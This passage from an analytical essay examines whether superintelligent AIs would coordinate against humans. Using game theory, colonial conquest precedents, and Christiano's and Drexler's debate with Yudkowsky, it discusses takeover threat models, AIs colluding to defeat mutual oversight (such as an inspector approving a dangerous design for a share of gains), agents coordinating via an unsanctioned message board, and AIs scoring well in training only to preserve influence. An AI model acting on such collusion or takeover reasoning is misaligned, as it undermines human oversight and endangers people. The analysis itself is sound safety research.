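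False inputs are another problem. Suppose A and B each run a program that attacks only if the other side breaks the treaty. Cryptography can prove that A's program ran correctly, but not that the report it received of B's violation was true. Sun and colleagues also warn that an agent could disrupt the communication network so that other agents' commitments never arrive.

Most commitment systems in use in 2023 did not rely on such proofs. Instead, they monitored participants and penalised those who broke the rules. Sun and colleagues say that this works poorly when cheating can occasionally bring an enormous gain, and mention losses of $20 million from such exploits. For superintelligences, the gain could be far larger than any penalty. If two AIs each held half the prize, for example, one might be able to seize the other's half by cheating. If monitors had a 90 per cent chance of catching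 it and confiscating a deposit, the deposit would have to exceed 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent of the prize, to deter it, which is more than the half it owns.

The AIs would also have to trust whoever ran the system. Public blockchains are shared records of transactions, and the operators who order those transactions can see them in advance and trade ahead of them for profit. The mediator could exploit what it knew in the same way, or take bribes to lie about which network a party was running. Spreading the mediator's job across many independent computers reduces this risk, but a single AI could easily pose as many separate participants and might secretly control most of those computers.

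### Striking instead of signing

An AI that is ahead of its rivals may prefer to attack them while they are still weak. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine this possibility with what they call the Lag-Attack-Defense model. In the simplest version, the first AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, while the second prepares a defence that would stop any attack. The lag is how far the second AI's development is behind the first's. Both need the same start-up time before they can prepare anything, so it makes no difference to who wins. The first AI prevails if

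attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the first AI starts preparing an attack that takes 30 days, and the second AI can't start preparing a defence until day 20. If the defence takes 15 days, it won't be ready until day 35, so the first AI wins. If it takes only 5 days, it will be ready on day 25 and both AIs will survive. A defence that takes as long to prepare as the attack will be too late, because the second AI starts later.

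Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be faster than defences, by analogy with cybersecurity. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if they found the same flaw. If both sides put in much more effort, the defender may gain the advantage, because it can find and repair almost every flaw.

One illustration of the model uses someone who expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. This person's probabilities imply at least a 92 per cent chance that the first AI conquers the second. In another, with an average lag of 15 units of time, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the chance is only about 0.3 per cent. These figures show how much the result depends on the assumptions, and are not forecasts.

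In the first illustration, 91 of the 92 percentage points come from cases where the lag is longer than the attack time. In those cases, the attack arrives before the second AI has finished starting up. The leader has no rival that could sign a treaty, so the quality of commitment devices makes no difference.

A treaty becomes possible if the second AI is running before the leader's attack is ready but will not have a defence by then. In the example with a 15-day defence, the AIs have ten days to negotiate, from day 20 to day 30. This is Powell's problem again, with the leader now the side about to lose power. Suppose conquest is worth 0.9 of the prize to the leader, but the leader can hold only 0.6 once both AIs have defences. The second AI would promise the leader slightly more than 0.9 in return for survival, but after day 35 it would have no reason to hand over anything beyond 0.6. If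 it cannot bind itself to the promise within those ten days, the leader attacks.

The second AI also has reason to distrust the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of their model partly because the leader would still gain by attacking after its rival had made concessions. They accept that the leader might keep an agreement if it had enough to gain from trade.

A leader that is unsure of victory must also consider what happens if its attack fails. Suppose it values victory at 1, peaceful coexistence at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0.4. It should attack if its chance of success is above about 17 per cent. If a failed attack were worth 0 to it, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour measures that make a failed attack worse for the attacker. They also favour keeping each AI unsure whether it is in the lead, because an AI that might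 be behind has more reason to defend itself.

Having more parties also helps an agreement hold. If a leader had a 92 per cent chance of defeating each of 19 rivals, and these chances were independent, it would have only about a 21 per cent chance of defeating them all. But the chances may not be independent, because rivals with similar software could all be vulnerable to the same attack.

If the AIs could not make binding agreements, humans would not necessarily get the balance of power that some people hope for. An AI far enough ahead could conquer the others, and humans would then face a single power that had never needed to coordinate with anyone. But several AIs could survive without trusting one another if defences were quick to build or attacks were too risky.

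Such a standoff might still not last, because real defences are never complete and need constant upkeep. Powell recounts that in 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Suppose two AIs each hold half the prize but must each spend 0.15 of it on defence, which leaves them 0.35 each. If they went to war instead, each would spend 0.1 on fighting and have an even chance of winning everything, for an expected gain of 0.4. Both would then rather fight than keep up defences they would not need if they could trust each other.

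## Why humans would be left out of the agreement

Even if superintelligences can agree on terms and enforce them, their agreement harms humans only if it leaves humans out. A treaty that gave each of twenty AIs its own region of space could also reserve Earth for humans. Premise 5 of the coordination argument is that the agreement would exclude humans, because they could not offer or threaten anything that would get them included, and no AI with enough influence to include them would use it that way.

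### Trust, speed and shares

Yudkowsky argues that humans would be left out because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, and so cannot verify its commitments. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* applies this argument to mergers. To join one, humans would need an exact statement of their values to combine with the AIs' goals, and a way to confirm that the successor contained it. If they had both, they could have built an aligned AI already. One of the AIs could give them the solution, but it could just as easily give them a convincing fake.

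People can check simpler agreements without reading any code. If an AI promises to keep the electricity on, for example, they can see every day whether it is on. But they cannot tell whether the AI will keep its promise once it no longer needs them, and, as Soares argued, an AI has little reason to be honest with people who could not have detected that it meant to cheat.

Ruthenis uses a story to illustrate the disadvantage of negotiating slowly. Two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. In return for protection, a clever member of the tribe offers to show one nation where the resources are and to lead its rival into a trap. The nation considers the offer seriously, but its diplomats meet the rival's many times before they next meet the tribe. They hint at the offer to win a concession on another matter, which makes the rival suspicious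 and the trap less likely to work. After a few more hints, the rival knows what the tribe has proposed and makes a better offer. The two nations then strike a deal at the tribe's expense, though they still dislike each other.

The story explains well why slow negotiators get poor terms, but it doesn't show that they get nothing. The rival nations can outbid the tribe because they have more to offer. If nobody but the tribe could find the mine, both nations would still need the tribe, however slow the talks were.

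The last reason is that, if no AI cares about humans, admitting them leaves a smaller share for each AI. Twenty equal AIs would get 5 per cent of the universe each, or about 4.76 per cent if humans joined on equal terms. But if humans wanted only a millionth of the universe, each AI's share would fall to 4.999995 per cent, and an AI that gained more than it lost from human cooperation would do better to let them in. So this reason, like the argument from speed, depends on whether humans have anything the AIs need.

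### When the weakest party is needed

A simple majority game shows when a weak party can demand a share. Each party has some percentage of all power, and any group with more than half can impose its will on the rest. Humans have leverage if some group would win with them and lose without them.

The Shapley value is a standard measure of this leverage. If the parties join a group one by one, a party's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which its joining brings the group above half.

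| AIs' shares | Humans' share | Smallest winning groups | Humans' Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45 | 10 | Any two of the three parties | 33% |
| 52, 38 | 10 | The stronger AI alone | 0 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 10 | Any two AIs | 0 |
| 24, 24, 24 | 28 | Humans and one AI, or all three AIs | 50% |
| 4.5 each (twenty AIs) | 10 | Humans and nine AIs, or twelve AIs | 14% |

If two AIs each hold 45 per cent of the total power and humans hold 10 per cent, any two of the three form a majority, so humans are as important as either AI, although each AI is more than four times as strong. If three AIs each hold 30 per cent and humans hold 10 per cent, no majority depends on humans, because any two AIs already have 60 per cent, while humans and one AI have only 40 per cent.

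Humans have the same 10 per cent in both cases, so their leverage depends on how the AIs divide the rest. With two AIs, humans have leverage as long as their share is larger than the gap between the AIs' shares. With three equal AIs, humans have leverage only if their share is larger than each AI's, which takes more than 25 per cent. A small increase past that threshold takes them from having no leverage to having more than any of the AIs.

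Having more AIs can therefore be better or worse for people. In the table, humans lose their leverage when the number of AIs goes from two to three, but they regain it with twenty small AIs because they are then the largest party. They would lose it again if the twenty AIs merged into three equal blocs, even if none of the mergers was aimed at them. They would also lose it if their share became negligible, except in the unlikely case of a near-exact tie. Defenders of the coordination argument expect the human share to shrink that far as AIs take over the factories, power stations and weapons that people now control.

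The game's most serious omission is what happens after one side wins. Suppose that AI A and the humans defeat AI B in the first example and divide B's 45 per cent in proportion to their own strength. A then has about 82 per cent and the humans have 18, so A can turn on them and take everything. If A and B instead defeat the humans and split their 10 per cent equally, each AI has half and neither can overpower the other. An alliance between the AIs is therefore easier to keep, but A could gain more by using the humans against B and then betraying them. Humans who foresaw this would support whichever AI was weaker, to stop either from winning.

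The game also treats humanity as a single party. If half the world's governments supported A and half supported B, each side would have 50 per cent and human support would not decide the outcome.

### Small states and partly aligned AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that humans could gain influence through coalitions, as small states do. The early European Economic Community shows that joining a coalition does not guarantee influence. From 1958 to 1972, a qualified majority in its Council required 12 of 17 votes. France, West Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. The other members' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's single vote could never raise a losing total to 12. Luxembourg did well anyway, but it had treaty protection, a veto over many important decisions and neighbours that did not want to seize its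 territory.

Humans would need less leverage if some of the AIs were on their side. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay argued that it attacked a weak version of the multipolar hope. Partly aligned AIs would all care somewhat about humanity, the commenter wrote, which gives them an obvious basis for a coalition that AIs with random goals lack. The commenter added that the other AIs might then ally against them out of necessity, and compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Ruthenis replied that many people hold the view he had attacked, but accepted that it was not the strongest argument of its kind.

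The wartime comparison is doubtful, because the Soviet Union was one of the Allies and shared an enemy with the democracies more than it shared their values. A better argument for such a coalition is that AIs might preserve humanity together when none would do so alone. Suppose that preserving humanity takes 0.1 per cent of all resources, and that ten equally strong AIs each own a tenth of everything and would give up at most 0.2 per cent of their own share to do it. A single AI would contribute at most 0.02 per cent of the total, which is not enough, but all ten together would contribute up to 0.2 per cent, twice what is needed.

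Each AI would still prefer that the others contribute, so superintelligences' skill at making binding agreements would help humans here too.

The AIs would have to care about actual people, though. An AI trained to win human approval might want something that only resembles approval, and might be able to get more of it from artificial substitutes for people. Ten AIs, each with a different distortion of human values, might not agree that living humans were worth preserving.

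### An AI that speaks for humans

People could also send an AI they trusted to negotiate for them. It could talk as fast as the others and inspect their code, which would solve the problems of both speed and verification. It would also bring power of its own. If one of the three AIs with 30 per cent represented humans, it and the humans would together have 40 per cent, against 30 per cent for each of the other two AIs, and any two of the three sides could win.

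To join the agreement through an AI delegate, humans would first have to build one, which may require solving the alignment problem for at least one system. The other AIs would then have to believe that the delegate could commit the people it represents. Dai saw much the same obstacle to merging with an AI that humans can correct. People could avoid the problem by giving the delegate permanent authority to bind them, but then they could not undo a mistake in choosing it.

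Having humans approve each major agreement, as the White House approves Elara-3's plan in the follow-up to *AI 2027*, is a sensible compromise. However, officials might have to rely on their own AI's explanation of what they were approving.

### Law as protection for the weak

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law To Values*, argues that people should care more about whether AIs obey the law than about what values the AIs have. He compares a world of vastly more capable robots to a country that someone chooses to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs affordable goods and security against theft. The neighbours' values matter much less, as long as the neighbours respect property. Hanson thinks humans could likewise live comfortably on what they owned if the robots used the same law among themselves as they did with people.

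The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which developers could prove that AIs, and any AIs those AIs created, would always have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson answers that older generations could instead pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, and that enforcing such contracts would be easier and safer than attempting those proofs.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs that can merge their utility functions don't need law among themselves, let alone law that also covers humans, so trying to preserve present legal institutions would probably be futile. He adds that even if many people survived in the comfortable retirement Hanson describes, most of what humanity might have achieved in the universe would be lost.

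Dai's reply depends on the case for merging. AIs that stayed separate would need rules about who owns what, and Hanson's hope would then depend on whether those rules covered people. Laws have often protected one group's property but not another's. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court refused to recognise land titles that private buyers had obtained directly from Native nations, while American courts continued to enforce property rights among settlers.

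An AI that fears falling behind its rivals might still want a rule that protects every owner, however powerless, as insurance. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance of one day being as weak as humans are now. It should then be willing to give up nearly a tenth of what it could lose in that case to have a reliable rule, and respecting human property might mean giving up much less. But the AIs could get the same insurance from a rule that protected all AIs and no humans. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest where it would be hard to separate AIs from humans in this way, for example if AIs and people owned companies together, or if uploaded human minds lived among the AIs.

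### Making peace with humans pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Courts could not enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would make both sides a little better off, and a war would end all future bargains.

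Trade can change the prisoner's dilemma into a different game. In the version used so far, each side gets 3 from peace but 5 from attacking a peaceful opponent. If trade raises the value of peace to 8, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. With these payoffs, a side does better by choosing peace if it thinks the other is more than 25 per cent likely to do the same. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights would also help the two sides reach the peaceful equilibrium, because it would show that humans intend to cooperate.

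They reject two simpler proposals. Threatening a misaligned AI with punishment achieves little if it already expects its owners to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down is hard to believe because humans could later break it and would gain by doing so. By contrast, an AI that owns property has something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it.

The proposal would also reduce an AI's reasons to join an alliance against humans, but Salib and Goldstein expect the rights to do little good once humans have no comparative advantage left. Comparative advantage means that people can be worth hiring even if an AI is better at everything, because doing their work would take the AI away from something more valuable. Salib and Goldstein think humans could keep this advantage much longer than many expect. As AIs make some goods very cheap, whatever they have not made cheap may become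 a larger part of the economy, as happened when farming became more productive.

However, comparative advantage shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them. Suppose the people of a town do work worth 5 to an AI, and the land and electricity they use would be worth 100 to it. The AI gains 5 by trading and 100 by taking the land and electricity. Trade is then better for the AI only if conflict, legal penalties or the reactions of other AIs would reduce its gain from taking them by more than 95. Salib and Goldstein do compare the value of trade with the value of conquest, and their case for peace is strongest while people still produce a great deal and could fight back.

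They also warn that private law rights might stop promoting peace if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves. For that reason, they would not let AIs reproduce freely, and would also withhold rights to privacy and self-improvement. Several AIs acting together could get most of what humans now provide by trading with one another, and would risk less by attacking. So the proposal is better suited to preventing an alliance among AIs than to making peace with an existing one.

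### What the colonial cases show

In the story, Ruthenis assumes that rival colonisers tend to cooperate against the people they colonise. The commenter who proposed a coalition of partly aligned AIs replied that colonial powers mostly fought one another, and that native peoples took sides. In what is now the United States, the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the commenter thought their choice of allies probably mattered. Ruthenis asked how often such strategies had left the colonised better off, and the commenter did not claim that they generally had. Even the Cherokee lost most of their homeland in the 1830s, when no European rival of the United States remained in the region to support them.

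The sixteenth-century conquests followed a different pattern, in which invaders allied with some locals against others. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes three of them:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. When he took the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies.
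- Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He took the emperor hostage, killed him and allied with some of the Inca generals.
- Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and the help of local allies.

The conquerors were also divided. Cortés was acting illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Pizarro's men fought among themselves before they had full control of Peru. Kokotajlo was astonished that they won anyway, and infers that AIs could take over the world while competing fiercely with one another.

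If he is right, humans could lose without the AIs ever acting as a single power. The cases support the fear behind premise 5 better than they support the claim that AIs would unite. They also show that a weak party's place in an alliance may be temporary. Cortés needed native allies to defeat the Aztecs, just as an AI might need human governments to defeat a rival, but his treaties with them did not last.

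In the short talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. The conqueror tries to look like the ruler whom others will accept, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. A commenter on the talk pointed out that the native peoples were already hostile to one another, rather than a single side that the Spanish divided, and looked for allies against the strongest local power. The city of Tlaxcala joined Cortés against the Aztec empire and received better treatment than other cities after the conquest. An alliance with the invaders could therefore benefit one group even though the region as a whole lost its independence. A government offered help by a superintelligence might reason in the same way.

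Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. Readers argued that he understated the role of disease. He added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

The Spanish also still needed the people they had defeated. According to the same commenter on the talk, the Spanish ruled through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. A superintelligence with enough robots might need human allies only until it had won, and would then have less reason than the Spanish did to reward them or keep them alive.

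## Whether AIs trained and arranged by people would collude

Some critics reject premise 1, that superintelligences pursue long-range goals of their own, which gives them a reason to look for partners. Developers choose what to reward in training, which AIs work together, and what information each one gets. If those choices produced AIs with nothing to gain from a deal, or no opportunity to make one, their skill at bargaining would hardly matter.

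The two best-known critics of this kind are Drexler and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also co-wrote the paper on FairBot.

### What counts as collusion

AIs collude when they coordinate in ways that the people they work for did not authorize and that harm those people's interests. For example, an AI inspector would be colluding with another AI if it approved that AI's dangerous design in return for a share of the gains. The term does not cover two AIs that split up a programming task as instructed.

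Other definitions of collusion are similar. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion* calls it "undesired cooperation". *Colosseum* (2026) uses the word for a coalition of agents that pursues secondary goals at the expense of the objective the whole group was supposed to share.

In 2026 researchers argued over whether collusion differs from cooperation, after a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. One side held that collusion is just cooperation people dislike. If one AI reports another's misconduct to humans, who then shut the offender down, the offender could say that the informer and the humans colluded against it. The other side held that collusion differs because it is secret. But friends who plan a surprise party are secretive too, and investigators found only rare and weak signs that OpenAI's agents were trying to avoid detection by humans.

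If the first side is right, training AIs to work together better also makes them better at colluding. Developers already train agents to coordinate on programming projects too large for one agent to do easily. Developers could not remove the ability to coordinate without losing the cooperation they want, so they would have to influence when AIs use it.

Economists have a similar dispute about pricing algorithms. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’*, argues that a case other researchers described as collusion involves one seller that behaves competitively and one that doesn't. He adds that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller that sets prices naively from one that is manipulating the market, and would have to act against both kinds of seller to keep prices competitive. AIs could likewise harm people through their combined behaviour without having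 agreed on anything.

### The cookie game

Yudkowsky once advised people who don't know how to do something safely with one AI not to imagine they could do it safely with two. Christiano disagreed in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). He pointed out that engineers often combine parts trained for different purposes. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one part produces artificial images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Neither part is trained to make the whole system work well, but training them against each other produces realistic images.

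He took the possibility of collusion seriously, though, and illustrated it with a game. Every day, each of two AIs has a chance to steal a cookie. If the theft succeeds, the thief gains 1. If the other AI stops it, that AI gains 1 and the thief loses 2.

An AI that sees the other stealing does better to stop the theft, because allowing it earns nothing. A thief that expects to be stopped does better not to steal. So it seems that neither AI will ever take a cookie, and each will earn 0. But both would earn more if they stole and let each other steal. The table shows what each AI would earn, with A's earnings first, on a day when both tried to steal.

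| | B lets A steal | B stops A |
|---|---|---|
| **A lets B steal** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **A stops B** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which interfering is defecting, and the usual solutions apply. For example, if each AI can bind itself to interfere only if the other does, both can steal safely.

Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose both AIs keep stealing until one of them interferes, after which neither steals again. An AI that interferes earns 2 that day and nothing afterwards, while one that never interferes earns 1 every day. If it values each day's reward at 90 per cent of the previous day's, stealing indefinitely is worth 10 to it, compared with 2 for interfering. The AI has no incentive to interfere as long as it values each day's reward at least half as much as the previous day's.

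A designer could try to prevent collusion by letting the AIs meet only once and ruling out commitments. But they might still coordinate if they could communicate, read each other's reasoning, or reason in similar ways. Christiano compares such a designer to someone who relies on an AI not being able to jump high enough to reach a cookie it wants. The arrangement is safe only if the designer has thought of everything the AI might try. On this view, anyone who builds a system from parts with different goals should expect the parts to find a compromise that suits them all.

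### Why training might not favour collusion

Christiano was not convinced that real AIs would behave like this. He argued that the usual way of training AIs need not produce agents that care about their total reward over many days, as the players in the cookie game do.

The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, makes a long series of small changes to a network, each of which improves the network's score on the situations it has just faced. Those situations may include the behaviour of another AI, which may itself be a response to what the network did earlier. But the method treats the situation as given when calculating each change, so it does not account for whether a different response would have led the other AI to behave better later.

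Under certain conditions, mathematicians can guarantee how well this method performs. After T rounds of training,

reward earned by the AI ≥ reward that any one fixed policy would have earned in the same situations − R(T).

The allowance R(T), called regret, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

Suppose A and B collude for a million days. A earns 1 a day from its own thefts and gives up another 1 a day by not stopping B's. A policy that stopped all of B's thefts would have scored a million more than A did. If the allowance is the square root of the number of rounds, it is only 1,000, so the guarantee rules out a million days of collusion. In reality, B would have retaliated as soon as A interfered, and the alternative policy would have earned much less. The comparison ignores this retaliation because it uses the thefts that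 actually took place. Both AIs therefore learn to interfere, the thefts stop, and each AI ends up with 0 a day instead of 1.

Christiano gave several other reasons for doubting that collusion is inevitable. An AI that cares only about the reward for its next decision is in effect a series of short-lived agents, which would find it hard to carry out a plan together. Developers also have some control over how an AI reasons about other AIs, and they would regard collusion as a fault. If a self-driving car's vision system began to distort its reports to get the steering system a better score, the engineers would have good reason to fix it.

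He also acknowledged that the guarantee assumes training cannot get stuck at a solution that only larger changes could improve, and that this isn't true of real neural networks. He added that training might produce a network that plans ahead and looks for allies, even though the training method does neither. In 2015 he saw little reason to expect this but thought it might be the source of the problem.

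Christiano broadly agreed that anyone who combines several agents with conflicting long-term goals should expect a compromise between those goals. He therefore accepts much of what Yudkowsky says about the kind of AI that premise 1 describes. They disagree about whether developers have to build AIs of that kind.

### Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin"

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano applies this reasoning to Yudkowsky's claim that one AI could bribe another to approve a dangerous design. He answers that realistic plans for having AIs inspect each other's work mostly don't rely on what the inspector wants. Developers can search for an AI that raises convincing objections to other AIs' proposals, and training will select against one that lets bad proposals through.

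Christiano says that Yudkowsky's position requires both that the AIs will want to cooperate with each other and that no behaviour developers can test for and reward would work as a check on them. If either claim is false, the argument fails, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky obscures this by switching between the two. Christiano also doubts that early AIs will coordinate by reading each other's code. He expects that code to be so messy that the AIs will have to judge one another by behaviour, much as people do.

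Developers can reward good objections only if they can recognise them. Christiano thinks they often could, because in almost every field checking work is much easier than producing it. Yudkowsky thinks people could not check plans that depend on facts about the world that only the AI understands.

A further difficulty is that sufficiently capable AIs with very different goals might all do whatever scores well in training, because that preserves their influence. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on this point. An AI inspector that behaved this way would raise excellent objections throughout its training, but might keep quiet when a real design would give it half the universe. Training would have made it good at finding objections without giving it a reason to keep raising them.

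### Training on long tasks

Christiano expected early powerful AIs to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine these skills in large projects. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards the model based on the final result and so makes it more or less likely to repeat everything it did along the way.

In the cookie game, an AI scored on each decision separately learns to interfere. Suppose instead that its score is the total for a 100-day task, and that its partner colludes until the AI interferes. The AI then scores 100 if it never interferes and 2 if it interferes on the first day. Training that tried both policies would favour collusion, because the partner's reaction now affects the score.

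A shared score makes cooperation even easier. If both AIs receive the sum of their payoffs, each scores 2 on a day when both steal and neither interferes, 0 if one interferes, and −2 if both do. Interfering always lowers the score of both AIs, so they have nothing to bargain over and no need to trust each other. AIs trained this way might learn a general habit of helping each other, which could persist when people wanted them to act as independent checks.

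Christiano's 2015 argument is therefore weaker for AIs trained like this. Such an AI can learn to give up reward now to influence another AI, as long as the benefit arrives before the task ends. But the argument still applies in part, because training cannot strengthen a collusive strategy until the AIs have happened to try it, and training gives no direct reward for anything that happens after the task. An AI trained on week-long tasks has not been rewarded for making sacrifices in return for a share of the galaxy, though it might acquire longer-range goals less directly.

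His 2022 reply holds up better after this change. Even if the designer learns from projects that last for weeks, developers can still score the inspector separately on each objection it makes. Experiments are needed to find out whether an AI that has also learned to be a loyal teammate would stop being one when asked to inspect.

### Drexler's conditions

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to consist largely of services that each perform a limited task, such as translating a text, designing a machine or criticising a design. A translation system could contain an enormous amount of knowledge about the world and still only translate. It would have no use for half the universe's resources, so another AI could not bribe it to collude by offering them.

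He also denies that a group of rational agents must behave like a single agent. There is no standard way to add up the members' utilities, and in game theory, rational agents may fail to reach a Pareto-efficient outcome. A group of AIs also differs from a single AI in practice, because a person can consult one AI and then its competitor.

He is too quick to conclude that a fixed function, a system that always gives the same response to the same input, cannot negotiate or adapt to another agent's purposes. FairBot is a fixed function, but it can cooperate with a program it has never encountered because that program's code is part of its input. A language model can likewise bargain during a conversation without any change to its weights. If a translation system does not collude, that is because of its narrow task and limited information.

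Drexler does not claim that collusion is impossible. He lists conditions that make it easier or harder.

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of AIs** | Few | Many |
| **Sensitivity to defectors** | The plan can work without everyone | One defector ruins the plan |
| **Diversity** | Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| **Communication** | Any AI can contact any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
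| **Repetition** | Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that are hard to observe |
| **Shared knowledge** | All the AIs know these circumstances, and know that the others do | The AIs lack shared knowledge of their strategic situation |

He argues that developers have ordinary practical reasons to prefer the conditions in the right-hand column. Several different AIs competing to answer a question give better answers than one, and critics with a different background catch more mistakes. Systems with few connections between their parts have fewer unwanted side effects. Using an unchanging model for one problem at a time gives more stable results.

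Whether having more AIs makes collusion easier or harder depends on how many of them a plot needs. One of Drexler's readers pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans. Both points can be right. The table shows the chance that enough AIs join a plot if each independently has a 70 per cent chance of joining.

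| | 3 AIs | 21 AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **All must join** | 34% | 0.06% |
| **A majority is enough** | 78% | 97% |

Adding AIs nearly eliminates the danger in the first row and increases it in the second. The AIs' choices must also be independent, because if all 21 are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 70 per cent in every case. Drexler accepts that people should sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information.

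### One workable arrangement

Drexler argues against the claim that superintelligent systems will inevitably collude, however people arrange them. A single workable arrangement in which they do not collude is enough to refute that claim, so critics cannot answer him by describing other arrangements that would fail.

A reader answered that copies of an AI are reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knows how to prevent it. The reader added that AIs working over the internet are hard to isolate from one another, that the most powerful language models learn from much of the same text, and that one large model may outperform a combination of smaller specialised ones. Drexler replied that each of these points shows only that some systems would be vulnerable. The reader said that developers still have to choose between approaches and need to know which are likely to succeed, and Drexler agreed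 that this also had to be weighed.

The logic is sound, but it leaves open how likely collusion is. Someone can accept everything Drexler says about inevitability and still think there is a 90 per cent chance that the AIs developers actually build will collude. Yudkowsky's claim was also only about what is probable. Drexler also has to show that his arrangement would work at superhuman levels of ability, and his case for this is plausible but so far untested.

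### Yudkowsky's replies to Drexler

When Drexler republished his argument in 2022, Yudkowsky answered that if 20 entities are much smarter than people and can all do better by cooperating, there is "a certain hubris" in imagining that people could make them defect. The AIs could cooperate without an especially clever plan. Each could estimate how the others were likely to behave, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

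Drexler said this was not an argument against his proposal, and that dismissing a promising approach to safety required "something like a theorem". Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to produce a formal proof. He granted that there must be some possible set of 20 superintelligences in which one would betray the rest, just as there must be a possible superintelligence that firmly believes 222 + 222 = 555. He cared about which of these possible systems developers could build with present training methods before it was too late.

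He also accepted that developers might be able to keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but asked what those AIs could do to stop stronger ones, built perhaps six months later, from destroying the world. Drexler called this the key question. He thought AIs that Yudkowsky would consider weak could still be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences against simulated attacks. People could use them to build strong defences before any dangerous AI existed, and put far more resources into those defences than a later attacker would have.

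Yudkowsky thought that giving one AI a narrow engineering problem and keeping it from thinking about minds at all would probably still fail, but would be safer than having AIs check one another. AIs that check one another have to think about other minds and deception, the subjects he would least like them to understand. Another participant doubted that careful developers would find suitable limited systems before less careful ones built something more general. A different commenter found Drexler persuasive about large, carefully designed groups, but thought two superintelligences in an unconstrained contest would almost certainly collude.

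### Where the two argue past each other

In his first reply, Yudkowsky assumes that the AIs are agents who would all prefer some joint outcome to the one people have planned for them. Drexler's main proposal is to avoid building such agents. He objects to calling the systems "superintelligences" because he regards intelligence as a capacity that a system can apply to a task, not a kind of being. A system with no preferences beyond its task will not look for a better joint outcome, however capable it is. Yudkowsky's reply therefore does not apply to this part of Drexler's case, though it would if training accidentally turned the services into agents, a risk Drexler acknowledges in his 2019 report.

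The two disagree more directly about Drexler's fallback. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested superintelligence, and gives the same list of conditions. He expects such an AI to realise that it is surrounded by unfamiliar systems, some with opposing roles, and to decide that a plot would be too risky. Yudkowsky expects it to find a way around conditions set up by less intelligent people. Neither man's argument settles whether designers can make those conditions hold against AIs that understand the conditions better than the designers do.

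Another difference is that Drexler describes what a careful developer could build, while Yudkowsky worries about what the least careful one will build. Drexler agrees that careless or malicious people may build something dangerous, so he thinks safety depends on strong defences as well as good design.

Drexler's arrangement requires someone to set it up, which limits its use to people who hope for a balance of power. Superintelligences that belonged to rival companies and states, or to nobody, would have no common designer. They might be few and able to contact one another freely. They would deal with each other repeatedly and know a good deal about their shared situation, and they might be able to overpower humans without every AI taking part. By five of Drexler's six conditions, collusion would be easy in such a world, and only the differences between the AIs' goals and histories would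 hinder it.

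## What present AI systems show

Superintelligences do not exist yet, so nobody can observe how they would treat one another. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett gives a reason to count today's systems as evidence anyway. He agrees that AIs will be able to coordinate, and that some will eventually do it much better than humans, but he expects this ability to grow gradually and to vary between AIs. He thinks AIs will probably take over running the world when they coordinate only modestly better than people do. In his view, the growing concentration of power would be visible early, and people could pull back if the harm looked too great.

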